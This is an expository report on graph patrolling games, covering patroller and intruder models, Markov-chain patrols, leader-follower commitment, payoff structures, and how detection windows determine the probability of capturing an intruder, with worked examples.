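# Graph patrolling games: payoffs, detection windows and the outcomes of an attack

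## What is a patrolling game, and where did the idea come from?

A patrolling game is a mathematical model of a guard who has more places to protect than she can watch at once. For example, a guard walks from room to room in a museum at night, and a thief needs several undisturbed minutes in one of the rooms to get a painting off the wall. She catches him only if she walks in while he is still at work. *Continuous Patrolling Games* (Alpern, Lidbetter and Papadaki, 2020) uses the museum guard as its illustration, and *Patrolling games* (Alpern, Morton and Papadaki, 2011) lists other cases with the same structure: police in a city with several jewellery shops, inspectors in a container yard, and air marshals on an airline's network.

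The model has two players. The patroller moves around to protect things, and the intruder chooses whether, when and where to attack. Each has to consider what the other will do, so the problem belongs to game theory, the study of decisions whose results also depend on other people's decisions.

### The map, the clock and the plans

The patroller moves on a graph, which is a set of points (vertices) with links (edges) between some of them. In the museum, the vertices are rooms and the edges are doorways. Other settings need a finer division, and the survey *Recent Trends in Robotic Patrolling* (Basilico, 2022) mentions vertices that range from the rooms of a floor plan to the cells of a regular grid. A vertex that holds something worth attacking is a target. Other vertices, such as corridors, matter only because the patroller has to cross them.

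Time is divided into turns. In the basic version, the patroller spends one turn moving along an edge to a neighbouring vertex and checking it. An attack on a target lasts a fixed number of turns, called the target's detection window, and the intruder cannot leave or do anything else until the window ends. The patroller captures the intruder by visiting the target within the window; otherwise, the outcome is penetration.

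A pure strategy is a complete plan with no randomness. For the patroller, this is a route; for the intruder, it may be a place and a starting time, or a rule such as "enter the east room as soon as the guard leaves it". A mixed strategy is a random choice among pure strategies, each with a set probability. To compare strategies, game theorists give each outcome a number for each player, called the payoff, and average the payoffs, weighted by the probability of each outcome. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest average payoff against a particular strategy of the opponent.

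### Why a predictable patrol fails

*Multi-Robot Perimeter Patrol in Adversarial Settings* (Agmon, Kraus and Kaminka, 2008) gives an example in which four evenly spaced robots circle a 100-metre fence at one metre per second. A robot passes each point every 25 seconds, and no other arrangement visits the points more often. An intruder needs 20 seconds to get through the fence. After watching the patrol for a minute, he can get in every time by starting just after a robot passes, because he finishes five seconds before the next one arrives.

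If the intruder had needed 30 seconds, the same patrol would have caught him every time, so a fixed route is not always a mistake. It becomes a problem when the detection window is shorter than the gap between visits and the intruder knows when the gap begins.

A smaller museum shows how randomness can help. Suppose there are three rooms, each with a door to the other two, and a theft takes two turns. A guard who always walks the same circuit returns to each room three turns after leaving it, one turn too late to catch a thief who entered as she left. Suppose instead that she tosses a fair coin each turn to decide which of the other two rooms to enter. If the thief enters the room she is just leaving, she cannot return on the first turn, but she returns on the second with probability 1/2. If he picks either of the other rooms, she enters it on the first turn with probability 1/2 and, if she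 doesn't, on the second turn with probability 1/2, so she catches him with probability 3/4. A sensible thief therefore chooses the room she is leaving, but his chance of success falls from certainty to 1/2.

She can do slightly better still by choosing each turn among all three rooms with equal probability, staying where she is if her own room comes up. She then misses any given room on two successive turns with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, so she catches the thief with probability 5/9 wherever he goes. The coin-tossing guard moved every turn, but she was less likely to catch the thief in one room than in the others.

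The thief in this example may know everything about the guard's method. *Regstar* (2021), a paper on computing patrols, notes that an intruder who knows the probabilities still cannot predict the outcome of each random choice. The thief's chances also depend on whether he can see the guard. If he doesn't know which room she is in, even the fixed circuit would succeed two times in three, provided she began it in a room drawn at random.

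But a patroller who moves at random may double back and neglect some corner for a long time. Amigoni, Basilico and Gatti, in *Finding the Optimal Strategies for Robotic Patrolling with Adversaries in Topologically-Represented Environments*, object to random patrols for this reason, noting that they are unpredictable but do not always serve the patroller well. Equal shares of time were right for three interchangeable rooms, but Alpern and colleagues (2011) warn that with *n* targets it may make no sense to spend 1/*n* of the time at each. One room may be at the end of a long corridor and another beside the main hall, so the patroller has to choose her probabilities carefully.

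### Markov chains

The usual way to write such probabilities down is a Markov chain, a random process in which the next step depends only on the present state. John, Díaz-García and colleagues (2026), in *Deceptive Stochastic Patrolling via Markov Chain Lifting*, describe the standard form. For every pair of vertices *i* and *j*, a number *p<sub>ij</sub>* gives the probability that a patroller at *i* moves next to *j*. The number is zero where the graph has no edge from *i* to *j*, and the numbers for each *i* add up to one. For the coin-tossing guard the whole patrol fits in a small table:

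| From \ to | Room A | Room B | Room C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room A | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Room B | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Room C | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Diaz Alvarenga (2024) explains in *On Patrolling Security Games, Modeling Agents, and Computing Viable Strategies* that the patroller uses the table as a schedule: she looks up the row for her current room, draws the next room from it, and repeats. A robot can patrol this way with hardly any memory or computing power, since an engineer can work out the numbers beforehand.

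A patrol of this kind is memoryless, meaning the patroller does not recall where she was before. This is a handicap on a ring of rooms, because she cannot tell whether a move continues in the same direction or turns back. A finite-memory patrol fixes this by letting the next move also depend on a small stored number, which could record, for example, her direction of travel.

### Zero-sum games and commitment

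So far the only question has been whether the guard catches the thief. Suppose the patroller gets 1 for a capture and 0 for a penetration, and the intruder gets the reverse. Game theorists call this a zero-sum game because whatever one side gains, the other loses. Strictly, the payoffs here add up to one rather than zero, but subtracting a constant changes nobody's choices. The value of such a game is the average payoff that the patroller can guarantee when both sides play as well as possible. With payoffs of 1 and 0, this is the probability of capture.

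Real interests are seldom so directly opposed. A painting may be worth more to the museum than to a thief who has to sell it in secret, and a prison sentence hurts the thief but gives the museum nothing. A game that allows for such differences is called general-sum, and a player in one can benefit from committing to a strategy and letting the opponent find out.

Suppose a museum has one room to protect and decides each night whether to hire a guard. The guard costs 1 and always catches a thief who comes. A theft costs the museum 10. The thief gains 4 if he succeeds and loses 4 if he is caught. When the two sides choose at the same time, neither can make the same choice every night. If the thief never came, the museum would stop hiring guards, and if it never hired one, he would come. In a Nash equilibrium, each side's strategy is a best response to the other's. In this game, that means the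 museum hires a guard on half the nights and the thief comes on one night in ten. The museum then loses an average of 1 a night, whether it hires a guard or not.

Now suppose the museum commits to hiring on half the nights, chosen at random, and the thief knows it. An attempt gains him nothing on average, so he may as well stay at home. The museum then pays only the wages, which average 1/2 a night. It behaves as it did before, but it can no longer be tempted to save on wages, and the thief knows that.

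This arrangement is a leader–follower, or Stackelberg, equilibrium. The leader commits to a strategy, and the follower, knowing it, plays a best response. When several responses are equally good for the follower, by convention he picks the one the leader prefers. A museum that didn't want to rely on this convention could hire slightly more often to break the tie. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved that the leader's equilibrium payoffs are at least as high as those from a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. In a zero-sum game, committing to the best mixed strategy leaves the leader's payoff unchanged.

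The patroller can be treated as a leader because she repeats her patrol night after night, while the intruder can hide and watch before he acts. Diaz Alvarenga accepts this as a description of the worst case but objects that real intruders can rarely watch the whole site for as long as they like. The objection is factually fair, but whether it counts against the assumption depends on the purpose of the patrol. Someone guarding toxic waste may well want a guarantee that holds against even the best-informed intruder.

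### Three lines of work

The mathematical study of patrols is older than patrolling games. In *Robust Patrol in a Dispersed Environment*, Mellor, Glazebrook and colleagues (2026) date it to the 1970s, when researchers worked out how to distribute police patrols among districts. Those researchers treated each district's crime rate as known, which is often reasonable over a few weeks but ignores burglars who notice where the patrol cars go and pick another street.

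Patrolling games also have roots in the Second World War. *Search Games* (Hohzaki, 2016) traces search theory to research on air defence in England and the US Navy's hunt for German submarines. Search games later added game theory to it. Roboticists, meanwhile, had been designing patrols that keep the gaps between visits short. This is a good aim when the danger is a leak or a fire, because its timing does not depend on where the robot is.

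Agmon and colleagues at Bar-Ilan University came to the problem from robotics. They asked how a team of robots circling a closed perimeter should randomise its movements when the adversary knows both the method and the robots' current positions. In their model, the robots carry on or turn back according to a single probability, chosen to make the weakest point of the perimeter as strong as possible. They deliberately kept the setting narrow because they wanted an exact answer that a computer could find quickly, whereas earlier work on randomised patrols had used approximate methods on broader problems.

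Basilico, Gatti and Amigoni (2009), at the Politecnico di Milano, extended the problem to sites that are not rings and targets that are not all alike. Their paper *Leader-Follower Strategies for Robotic Patrolling in Environments with Arbitrary Topologies* allowed any graph and let the patroller and the intruder value the same place differently. They also criticized a model in which the patroller chose a whole route at a time and moved between any two areas without delay. In a companion paper, *A Formal Framework for Mobile Robot Patrolling in Arbitrary Environments with Adversaries* (2009), they explained that an intruder could watch the first steps of such a route and then choose when to attack. In their own model, the patroller decides one move at a time and the intruder may wait forever.

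In *Patrolling security games*, Basilico, Gatti and Amigoni (2012) then connected this work to security games, which model how to protect many targets with too few guards. Researchers had already applied one such model to checkpoints at Los Angeles International Airport. But existing methods had each side decide only once. Basilico, Gatti and Amigoni studied how to compute a good patrol of a large site when the intruder can keep watching while the patrol is under way.

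Alpern and colleagues (2011) came from search games and operations research, the mathematics of planning and logistics. They imagined a scheduler planning a guard's shift, knowing that an attack will come at some vertex at some time during it. They asked which random mixture of walks gives the best guaranteed chance of intercepting the attack, and how that chance depends on the shape of the graph. To get formulas rather than computer output, they assumed that all targets are equally valuable and that an attack always happens.

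In the perimeter and Milan models, the intruder knows where the patroller is when he strikes, while in the 2011 game he picks his place and time without that knowledge. This difference matters at least as much as the one Alpern and colleagues (2020) later drew between their zero-sum game and earlier Stackelberg versions. Their distinction is not entirely clean, because the perimeter problem is itself essentially zero-sum. Basilico and colleagues (2012) point out that its intruder has no preference among the segments and goes where capture is least likely.

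The three groups also used different names for the same things, and later authors have mixed the terms. The rest of the discussion uses the terms in the first column below.

| Term | Perimeter patrol | Patrolling security games | Zero-sum patrolling games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patroller | robots | patroller, defender | Patroller |
| Intruder | adversary, penetrator | intruder, attacker | Attacker |
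| Vertex | segment | cell, vertex | node |
| Detection window | time to penetrate | penetration time | length of the attack interval |
| Capture | penetration detection | intruder-capture | interception |

In work on perimeter patrol, "penetration" includes the attempt, so a robot can detect a penetration in progress. In the Milan papers, it means the outcome in which the intruder attacks without being caught. This report uses the second meaning from here on.

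## How are the players, the targets and the outcomes specified?

Many later models are variants of the patrolling security game that Basilico and colleagues defined in 2012, so it helps to know the original in detail.

### The site and the players

The site is a directed graph, meaning each edge has a direction. An ordinary door between two rooms counts as two edges, one each way, and a turnstile counts as one. The patroller can stay at a vertex only if the graph has an edge from that vertex to itself.

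Some of the vertices are targets. For each target *t*, whoever sets up the model has to supply three numbers:

- *v*<sub>p</sub>(*t*), the value to the patroller of keeping the target safe
- *v*<sub>i</sub>(*t*), the value to the intruder of a successful attack on it
- *d*(*t*), its detection window, a whole number of turns and at least one

A target may be a valuable place, such as a house, or a way into one, such as a door. Detection windows can differ within one building, since a thief needs longer to open a safe than to empty a display case.

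The two players can value the same target differently, and each player's values are meaningful only relative to that player's other values. If a painting is worth 3 to the patroller and 5 to the intruder, it doesn't follow that the intruder wants it more. Doubling everything the intruder stands to gain or lose would not change his choices.

The game has one patroller, one intruder and an infinite horizon, meaning that it has no last turn. Kůr, Musil and Řehák (2025), in *Memory Assignment for Finite-Memory Strategies in Adversarial Patrolling Games*, consider an infinite horizon suitable for round-the-clock surveillance and a fixed end sufficient for a single eight-hour shift. In the 2012 game, a theft next year is also worth as much to the intruder as a theft tonight, so he has no reason to settle for the second-best moment.

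### One turn of the game

On each turn, the players choose their actions at the same time. The patroller plays *move*(*j*), where *j* is a vertex she can reach along one edge. She arrives there on the next turn and checks it. The intruder plays either *wait* or *enter*(*t*) for some target *t*.

The intruder starts outside the site. He knows which vertices the patroller has visited and the probabilities she uses to choose her next move, but not the move she is choosing this turn. The patroller sees him only if they are at the same vertex, so her choice can depend on where she has been but not on what he has done. Her strategy assigns a probability to each possible next vertex, given the list of vertices she has visited so far, called the history. The intruder's strategy assigns a probability to each target and to waiting, given the same history.

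Suppose a site has two targets, A and B, at either end of a corridor C, and the window at A is three turns. On turn 10 the patroller is in the corridor. She plays *move*(B), and the intruder plays *enter*(A). On turn 11 she finds nobody at B, so the intruder may be at A or still outside. If she goes straight back through the corridor, she reaches A on her third move, counting the move to B, which is just in time, but if she spends an extra turn at B, she is too late.

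Once the intruder attacks, he cannot leave, even if he hears the patroller coming. Watching the patroller can therefore help him only before the attack. The game ends when the patroller finds him or the detection window runs out.

Basilico and colleagues count these turns in two slightly different ways. Under their definition of the outcomes, an intruder who enters on turn *k* can be captured from turn *k* to turn *k* + *d*(*t*) − 1. In the corridor example these are turns 10, 11 and 12, so the patroller, who arrives on turn 13, would miss him. But their formula for the capture probability gives her *d*(*t*) moves after he enters, so she catches him. The formula is the better guide because their algorithms use it. It also agrees with the museum example, in which a two-turn theft left the guard two moves.

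The intruder can either stay out forever or follow a plan of the form "enter *t* once the patroller has followed history *h*", where *h* can be of any length. Against a memoryless patrol, the only part of the history that matters is the patroller's current vertex. In the corridor example, the intruder then has six ways to attack, one for each pairing of a target with a patroller position, and a seventh plan of staying out.

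### Outcomes and payoffs

Besides capture and penetration, the game has a third outcome, no attack, in which the intruder waits on every turn.

The patroller's payoff is the total value, to her, of all the targets that the intruder has not penetrated. She gets the full sum if she captures him or he never attacks, and the sum minus *v*<sub>p</sub>(*t*) if he penetrates target *t*. The intruder gets 0 if he never attacks, *v*<sub>i</sub>(*t*) if he penetrates *t*, and −ε if she captures him, where the penalty ε is positive and is the same wherever she captures him.

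Suppose that A is worth 3 to the patroller and 5 to the intruder, that B is worth 2 to her and 1 to him, and that ε = 1. The payoffs are then:

| Outcome | Patroller | Intruder |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 | 0 |
| Capture | 5 | −1 |
| Penetration of A | 2 | 5 |
| Penetration of B | 3 | 1 |

Subtracting 5 from every payoff in the patroller's column would not change her decisions, and it would show her losses directly. Her loss would be 0 after a capture or no attack, 3 if she loses A, and 2 if she loses B. Kůr and colleagues express her payoffs this way, as damage she tries to keep low.

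Both players are risk neutral, so they care only about their average payoff. If the patroller catches one in three of the intruders who attack A, an attack there leaves her with an average of 1/3 × 5 + 2/3 × 2 = 3. She also keeps 3 if she is certain to lose B, so she should be indifferent between the two. A curator who dreads losing A might well prefer to give up B. To represent such a person, Basilico and colleagues proposed in 2009 replacing the sum of values with a concave function of it, in which each extra unit of value matters less than the one before.

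The table also shows why the players' interests are not simply opposed. An intruder who stays out instead of getting caught avoids a penalty, while the patroller's payoff is the same either way. This would be true even if the two sides valued every target equally. Basilico and colleagues call the game with equal values "essentially zero-sum". They set the no-attack outcome aside, solve the rest as a zero-sum game, and then check whether the intruder would rather stay out.

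But this does not work when the penalty is positive and the targets differ in value. Suppose both players value A at 3 and B at 1, and the penalty ε is 1. If an attack on B always succeeds, the intruder gains 1 and the patroller loses 1. If an attack on A succeeds half the time, he again gains 1/2 × 3 − 1/2 × 1 = 1 on average, but she loses 3/2. He is indifferent between the attacks and she is not, which cannot happen in a zero-sum game. A patroller who treats the game as zero-sum still guarantees herself a payoff, though perhaps not the highest one available. Without a penalty, this problem does not arise.

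### Why a capture earns no bonus

The patroller gets no more for catching an attacker than for facing no attack. In one of their 2009 papers, Basilico and colleagues presented this as a simplification and remarked that the model could handle other cases. By 2012 they were arguing for it, on the grounds that if a capture earned something extra, the patroller might prefer an attack she could fail to stop to no attack. They call this unreasonable, since her main purpose is to preserve as much value as possible.

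A little arithmetic shows when it would happen. Let *S* be the total value of the targets to the patroller, *b* the bonus for a capture, and *P* the probability that she captures an intruder who attacks *t*. Her average payoff from such an attack is

*P*(*S* + *b*) + (1 − *P*)(*S* − *v*<sub>p</sub>(*t*)) = *S* + *Pb* − (1 − *P*)*v*<sub>p</sub>(*t*).

With no attack she gets *S*, so she prefers an attack whenever *Pb* exceeds (1 − *P*)*v*<sub>p</sub>(*t*). For target A, which is worth 3 to her, a bonus of 2 makes her prefer an attack if she catches more than three in five intruders. A smaller bonus does not remove the problem, because some capture probability below 1 will always satisfy the condition. With a bonus of 0.1, she would prefer an attack on A if she caught about 97% of intruders there.

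This matters because it can change which patrol the patroller chooses, and the intruder responds to that choice. Suppose the payoffs are those in the table and she has two patrols to choose from. One catches the intruder nine times in ten wherever he attacks, and the other catches him three times in four. Against the stronger patrol, an attack on A gives him an average of 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.4, and an attack on B gives him less, so he stays out and she gets 5. Against the weaker patrol, an attack on A gives him 0.25 × 5 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.5, so he attacks. Without a bonus for catching him, she then gets 4.25 on average, so she prefers the stronger patrol. With a bonus of 2, she gets 5.75 on average from the weaker patrol, so she chooses it and he attacks.

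Andreozzi (2004), in *Rewarding policemen increases crime*, found a similar effect in an inspection game, a simpler model in which an inspector decides whether to check on someone deciding whether to break the law. When the inspector can commit to a strategy first, giving him stronger incentives to enforce the law makes infractions more frequent. That game has no graph or detection window, so the perverse effect doesn't depend on the details of patrolling.

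However, the argument depends on the intruder being free to stay away. *An Efficient Heuristic Approach for Security Against Multiple Adversaries* (Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, 2007) describes an earlier game in which a security agent patrols a row of houses and earns a reward for catching the robber, who must choose a house to rob. Because he always attacks, the reward cannot make the agent prefer an attack to no attack, but it can affect which house she would rather he chose.

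A bonus for capture might also be defensible when a capture has real benefits that the game leaves out. A game with only one attack, for example, leaves out the later thefts that imprisoning a thief would prevent. If those thefts would have cost the museum 2 on average, a bonus of 2 is an estimate of that benefit, and the patroller may be right to prefer a likely capture to no attack. A museum that pays its guards for each arrest without expecting any such benefit would be making the mistake that Basilico and colleagues had in mind.

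### What the simplifications leave out

In the basic game, the intruder appears directly on his target and vanishes from it afterwards. Basilico and colleagues think this assumption fits sites where a patroller can detect only an intruder who is standing still. Elsewhere, it makes the site look less safe than it is, because it ignores the chance of meeting him in a corridor on his way in or out. It can also lead to the wrong patrol. Basilico and colleagues pointed out in 2009 that if intruders have to walk and every route from outside passes through one doorway, a guard does best to stand in that doorway permanently, which would be useless against an intruder who can appear anywhere.

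The patroller notices everything at her current vertex and nothing beyond it. A real guard may see the length of a gallery or walk past a hidden thief, so this assumption can understate or overstate what she detects. Kůr and colleagues model missed attacks with blind targets, where each visit reveals an attack only with a certain probability. In the 2012 game, checking a vertex takes no time once the patroller has arrived. Basilico's survey lists a separate "patrolling cost" for the effort of checking, which would be higher for a warehouse than for a cupboard.

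Every edge takes one turn to cross. This suits a software agent that moves between the nodes of a sensor network, one of the applications that Basilico and colleagues mention, but few buildings have equally spaced rooms. A modeller can represent a long corridor by adding vertices along it, but the patroller can then turn back halfway, which may be unrealistic, and each added vertex makes the best patrol harder to compute. Kůr and colleagues instead give every edge its own crossing time. Reversing takes no extra time in the basic game, but in one version of Agmon and colleagues' perimeter model, a robot loses a turn whenever it reverses.

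The restriction to a single attack is the hardest of these to defend where the danger is an organised group. It also hides an assumption in the patroller's payoff, which is the sum of the values of the targets she keeps. This sum is harmless with one attack, because she can lose at most one target. With several attacks, it would imply that losing two targets is exactly as bad as the two separate losses added together, which is false if, say, one target is the backup for the other.

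De Nittis and Gatti (2018), in *Facing Multiple Attacks in Adversarial Patrolling Games with Alarmed Targets*, use the Paris attacks of November 2015 as their example, concentrating on three places that the attackers struck at about the same time, all within little more than a kilometre of one another. In their game the attacker has several people to send, all at once or one after another, and every target has an alarm that alerts the patroller when it is under attack. The attacker can therefore use one person to draw the patroller away from a valuable target, then send another there. This is impossible in the 2012 game, where the patroller has no alarms to respond to and the first capture ends the game.

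A patroller who faces a group of attackers also has to guess how many there are. De Nittis and Gatti show that an error of one, in either direction, can leave her with an arbitrarily small fraction of what she would have kept had she known the number. They think the ratio is a misleading measure here and prefer the difference between the two payoffs, which grows with the size of the error.

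## What is a detection window, and how does it set the chance of capture?

Once an attack has begun, the payoffs depend only on whether the patroller reaches the target before the detection window ends. The layout of the site affects the payoffs by changing how long the patroller takes to get there. If the window is four turns, a patroller who walks straight to the target will arrive in time only if they start at most four doors away.

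### What the window measures

The intruder's task during the window depends on the setting. Kůr and colleagues give the example of picking a lock, and in the perimeter problem the intruder is getting through the fence. Lin, Atkinson and colleagues (2013), in *A Graph Patrol Problem with Random Attack Times*, also count spying on a site and planting a bomb as attacks. For a bomb, the window covers the planting, and it includes the wait before the explosion only if the patroller could find and defuse the bomb during that wait.

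In all these models, the payoff doesn't depend on when during the window the patroller arrives. She loses nothing whether she catches a thief on the first turn or the last. This is reasonable for picking a lock, which does no harm until the lock opens, but not for a fire, which does damage from the start.

Suppose the patroller has made *w* moves since the attack on target *t* began and has not yet visited *t*. If the shortest path there from her current vertex takes more than the remaining *d*(*t*) − *w* moves, the attack will succeed whatever she does next. Basilico and colleagues give an example in which the patroller starts nine moves from a target with a window of nine. If she spends her first two moves returning to her starting vertex, she has seven left for a nine-move walk. Their program stops following a path as soon as the target is out of reach, which roughly halves the number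 of variables.

But the patroller has no alarm, so she doesn't know to hurry. Being close enough makes a capture possible, but how likely it is depends on where her ordinary patrol happens to take her during the attack.

### Counting the turns

A modeller has to convert minutes into turns, and rounding can change the result. If a theft takes two and a half turns and the thief starts just as the guard leaves, she can catch him by returning after one or two turns, but not after three. The window should therefore be two turns, because rounding up to three would count a visit that comes too late as a capture.

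Authors also differ about which turns to count. In the game of Alpern and colleagues, an attack occupies *m* consecutive periods, and the patroller intercepts it if she is at the target in any of them. An attack with *m* = 4 that begins in period 10 therefore covers periods 10 to 13. Basilico and colleagues' probability formula starts one turn later, so it would cover turns 11 to 14. John and colleagues likewise start counting from the patroller's first move.

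Both ranges contain four turns, so which one applies matters only to an intruder who can see the patroller. If he makes his decision on turn 10 and the window runs from 11 to 14, he doesn't know where she will be when it opens. If the window runs from 10 to 13, he can already see where she is on the first of the four turns and can choose a target somewhere else.

In a small example from Kůr and colleagues, three rooms stand in a row, A–X–B. The end rooms, A and B, are targets with detection windows of four turns, and X is only a passage between them. From either end, the patroller must return to X. Suppose that at X she tosses a fair coin to choose which end to visit next.

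Suppose the intruder enters A when she is at B. Her first move takes her to X, and her second takes her to A with probability 1/2. If she returns to B instead, her third move takes her to X again, and her fourth takes her to A with probability 1/2. With four moves, she catches him with probability 3/4. If the turn on which he enters counts as one of the four, she has only three moves and one chance to reach A, so the probability is 1/2.

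The same patrol, on the same site with the same stated window, can therefore have a capture chance of 3/4 or 1/2. Kůr and colleagues get 1/2 because they let the intruder see which way the patroller turns at X. Comparing figures from two papers therefore requires checking what the intruder sees and when the window starts. From here on, a window of *d* turns gives the patroller *d* moves after the intruder enters, and the intruder sees her position but not her next move.

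### Calculating the capture probability

On a larger graph, listing paths by hand soon becomes impractical. Adding up the patroller's chances of being at the target on each move is quicker, but it can overstate the chance of capture. In the example, starting from B, she is at A on the second move with probability 1/2 and on the fourth with probability 1/2. These add up to 1, which would make capture certain, but the sum counts twice the paths on which she visits A both times.

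Basilico and colleagues avoid this by following only the paths that have not yet touched the target. Suppose the intruder enters target *t* when the patroller is at vertex *i*. Let *g<sub>w</sub>*(*j*) be the probability that after *w* moves she is at vertex *j* and has not visited *t* since he entered. For every vertex *j* other than *t*,

*g*<sub>1</sub>(*j*) = *p<sub>ij</sub>*

*g<sub>w</sub>*(*j*) = Σ<sub>*x* ≠ *t*</sub> *g*<sub>*w*−1</sub>(*x*) *p<sub>xj</sub>*

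As before, *p<sub>ij</sub>* is the probability that a patroller at *i* moves next to *j*. To be at *j* after *w* moves without having visited the target, she must have been at some other vertex *x* one move earlier, also without having visited it, and then moved from *x* to *j*. Leaving *t* out of the sum discards every path on which she has already caught him. After *d*(*t*) moves, whatever probability remains belongs to paths on which he succeeds, so the capture probability is

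*P* = 1 − Σ<sub>*j* ≠ *t*</sub> *g*<sub>*d*(*t*)</sub>(*j*).

For an attack on A that begins when the patroller is at B, the calculation runs as follows:

| Move | At X, A not yet visited | At B, A not yet visited | First visit to A on this move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

After four moves, the chance that she has not caught the intruder is 1/4, so *P* = 3/4. If the intruder enters A just as she leaves it, the table is the same, because her first move again takes her to X. If she starts from X, she can reach A on the first and third moves instead of the second and fourth, and *P* is still 3/4. By symmetry, the same holds for attacks on B. The intruder therefore gains nothing by waiting for her to reach a particular room.

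John and colleagues get the same number by adding up the last column, which gives the probability of a first arrival on each move. They repeat the calculation for every pairing of a target with a patroller position and score the patrol by the lowest result. This score suits an intruder who cares only about avoiding capture, but one who prefers some targets to others may accept a higher risk to attack a preferred target.

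A patroller who favours one target protects the other less well. If she turns towards A with probability *p*, she catches an intruder at A with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)² and an intruder at B with probability 1 − *p*². At *p* = 0.6 these are 0.84 and 0.64, compared with 0.75 at both targets when *p* = 0.5. The squares appear because she chooses at X twice within the window. Longer windows give higher powers, which is one reason the best patrol of a large site is hard to compute.

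### Why the spacing of visits matters

The patroller can do better on this line without flipping a coin. If she repeats the walk A, X, B, X, she returns to each target every four turns, so she catches every intruder. She has to remember at X which end she just came from, so the patrol cannot be memoryless.

Over the long run, she spends a quarter of her turns at A whether she follows the fixed route or uses the coin. But with the coin, she sometimes goes to B several times in a row, leaving A alone for longer than four turns, and at other times returns to A sooner than necessary. In *Optimal Patrol to Uncover Threats in Time When Detection Is Imperfect*, Lin, Atkinson and Glazebrook (2014) proved that, for a single location visited at a given rate, equal spacing detects the most attacks when attackers arrive at random moments. Against an attacker who watches, equal spacing is an advantage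 only if the gaps fit inside the window.

The next table gives the lowest capture probability for both patrols on the line as the window at each target changes.

| Window | Coin at X | Fixed route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 4 | 3/4 | 1 |
| 5 | 3/4 | 1 |
| 6 | 7/8 | 1 |

A longer window never makes the patroller worse off. Alpern and colleagues prove this for their own game by noting that a patrol which intercepts an attack also intercepts any longer attack that includes it. But the benefit of an extra turn varies. With a window of three turns the fixed route is certain to fail, and with four it is certain to succeed. Going from four to five helps neither patrol, because on this line the patroller always needs an even number of moves to return to a target. A museum considering a stronger lock should therefore ask whether the added delay leaves time for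 another visit.

The table also shows the risk of relying on an estimate of the window. A patroller who believes the window is four turns will choose the fixed route. If it is actually three, an intruder who watches her will always succeed, whereas using the coin would have stopped him half the time.

### Unequal distances and intruders who walk

When edges take different times to cross, a patroller who arrives at *j* on turn *w* must have left the previous vertex *x* earlier by exactly the crossing time from *x* to *j*. Basilico and colleagues therefore replace *g*<sub>*w*−1</sub>(*x*) with the probability for that earlier turn.

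Suppose the walk between X and B takes two turns instead of one, while the windows stay at four. The fixed route now takes six turns, so an intruder who enters A as the patroller leaves will always succeed. With the coin, she is back at A after two turns with probability 1/2, but if she turns towards B she cannot return before the sixth turn. Her lowest capture probability with the coin therefore falls from 3/4 to 1/2, but the coin is now the better choice because the fixed route's lowest capture probability is zero.

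Basilico and colleagues also describe an intruder who has to walk to his target. He picks a path from an entrance, and the patroller can catch him at any vertex along it. Instead of discarding paths that touch a fixed target, the calculation discards those on which she is at the same vertex as he is on the same turn. (Their printed formula gives the probability that he escapes, and it has to be subtracted from one.)

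Suppose the intruder comes in at X and walks to A, where he needs four turns. Their formula allows a turn for each vertex on his path plus the window, so the patroller has six moves to find him. If she is at A or B when he sets out, she meets him at X on her next move. He therefore waits until she is leaving X. Her second move brings her back to X, but by then he has reached A. She then has two chances to find him there, on her third and fifth moves, and catches him with probability 3/4. Although the walk exposes him for longer, it does not make him easier to catch.

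This figure rests on the questionable assumption that the patroller can pass the intruder without noticing him. Half the time, her first move takes her to A, and she then walks back to X while he walks from X to A. They must pass each other in the doorway, but the formula compares their positions only at the vertices, so it doesn't count this as a meeting. If she would notice him there, the capture probability is 7/8. A model with walking intruders should therefore check the edges as well as the vertices, unless the two players could pass unseen.

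### Visits that miss the intruder

So far, a patroller who arrives in time always finds the intruder. Lin and colleagues (2014) instead suppose that each visit to location *i* reveals an attack with probability *α<sub>i</sub>*. Their example is an unmanned aircraft, which can spot a target more easily in a desert than in a forest. If the patroller visits the location *m* times during the window, the attack goes unnoticed with probability (1 − *α<sub>i</sub>*)<sup>*m*</sup>. In the calculation, each visit to the target now multiplies a path's probability by 1 − *α<sub>i</sub>* instead of reducing it to zero.

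Let *α* = 0.8 at both ends of the original line, where every edge takes one turn. The fixed route includes one visit to each target in any four turns, so the patroller's chance of capture falls from 1 to 0.8. With the coin, she makes no visit with probability 1/4, one with probability 1/2 and two with probability 1/4. She catches the intruder with probability

1/2 × 0.8 + 1/4 × (1 − 0.2²) = 0.64.

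Multiplying the old figure of 3/4 by 0.8 gives 0.6, which is too low because it leaves out the chance that a second look catches an attack the first one missed. The fixed route is still better here, but it no longer guarantees a capture.

The formula assumes that each look is independent of the last. This is plausible if the patroller misses things because her attention wanders, but much less so if the thief has found a good hiding place, since she may then walk past him every time. A second visit then adds little, and the formula overstates the chance of capture for patrols with repeated visits.

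Missed attacks also make planning harder. When detection is perfect, the patroller knows a location is clear once she has visited it, so she needs to know only how long ago she last visited each one. When detection is imperfect, she may have missed an intruder on both her last visit and the one before, so both visits affect the chance that he is there now. Lin and colleagues therefore have her keep a list of the locations she has visited within the length of the longest possible attack. With seven locations, all directly connected, and attacks of up to seven turns, there are 7<sup>6</sup> = 117,649 such lists.

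### Windows of random length

The detection window may be random, for example when an intruder doesn't know how long a lock will take to open. The capture probability for a given patroller position and target is then the average of the capture probabilities for each possible window, weighted by how likely each window is. This generally differs from the capture probability for the average window.

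Suppose that on the original line, again with perfect detection, a theft takes either two or six turns with equal probability, and neither player knows which in advance. The fixed route always caught a theft of four turns, which is the average here, but an intruder who enters A as the patroller leaves it now finishes before she returns half the time, so the capture probability is only 1/2. With the coin, it is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 7/8 = 11/16, or about 0.69, so the coin is now the better patrol. Compared with a theft that always takes four turns, the uncertainty reduces the capture probability by half on the fixed route but by less than a tenth with the coin.

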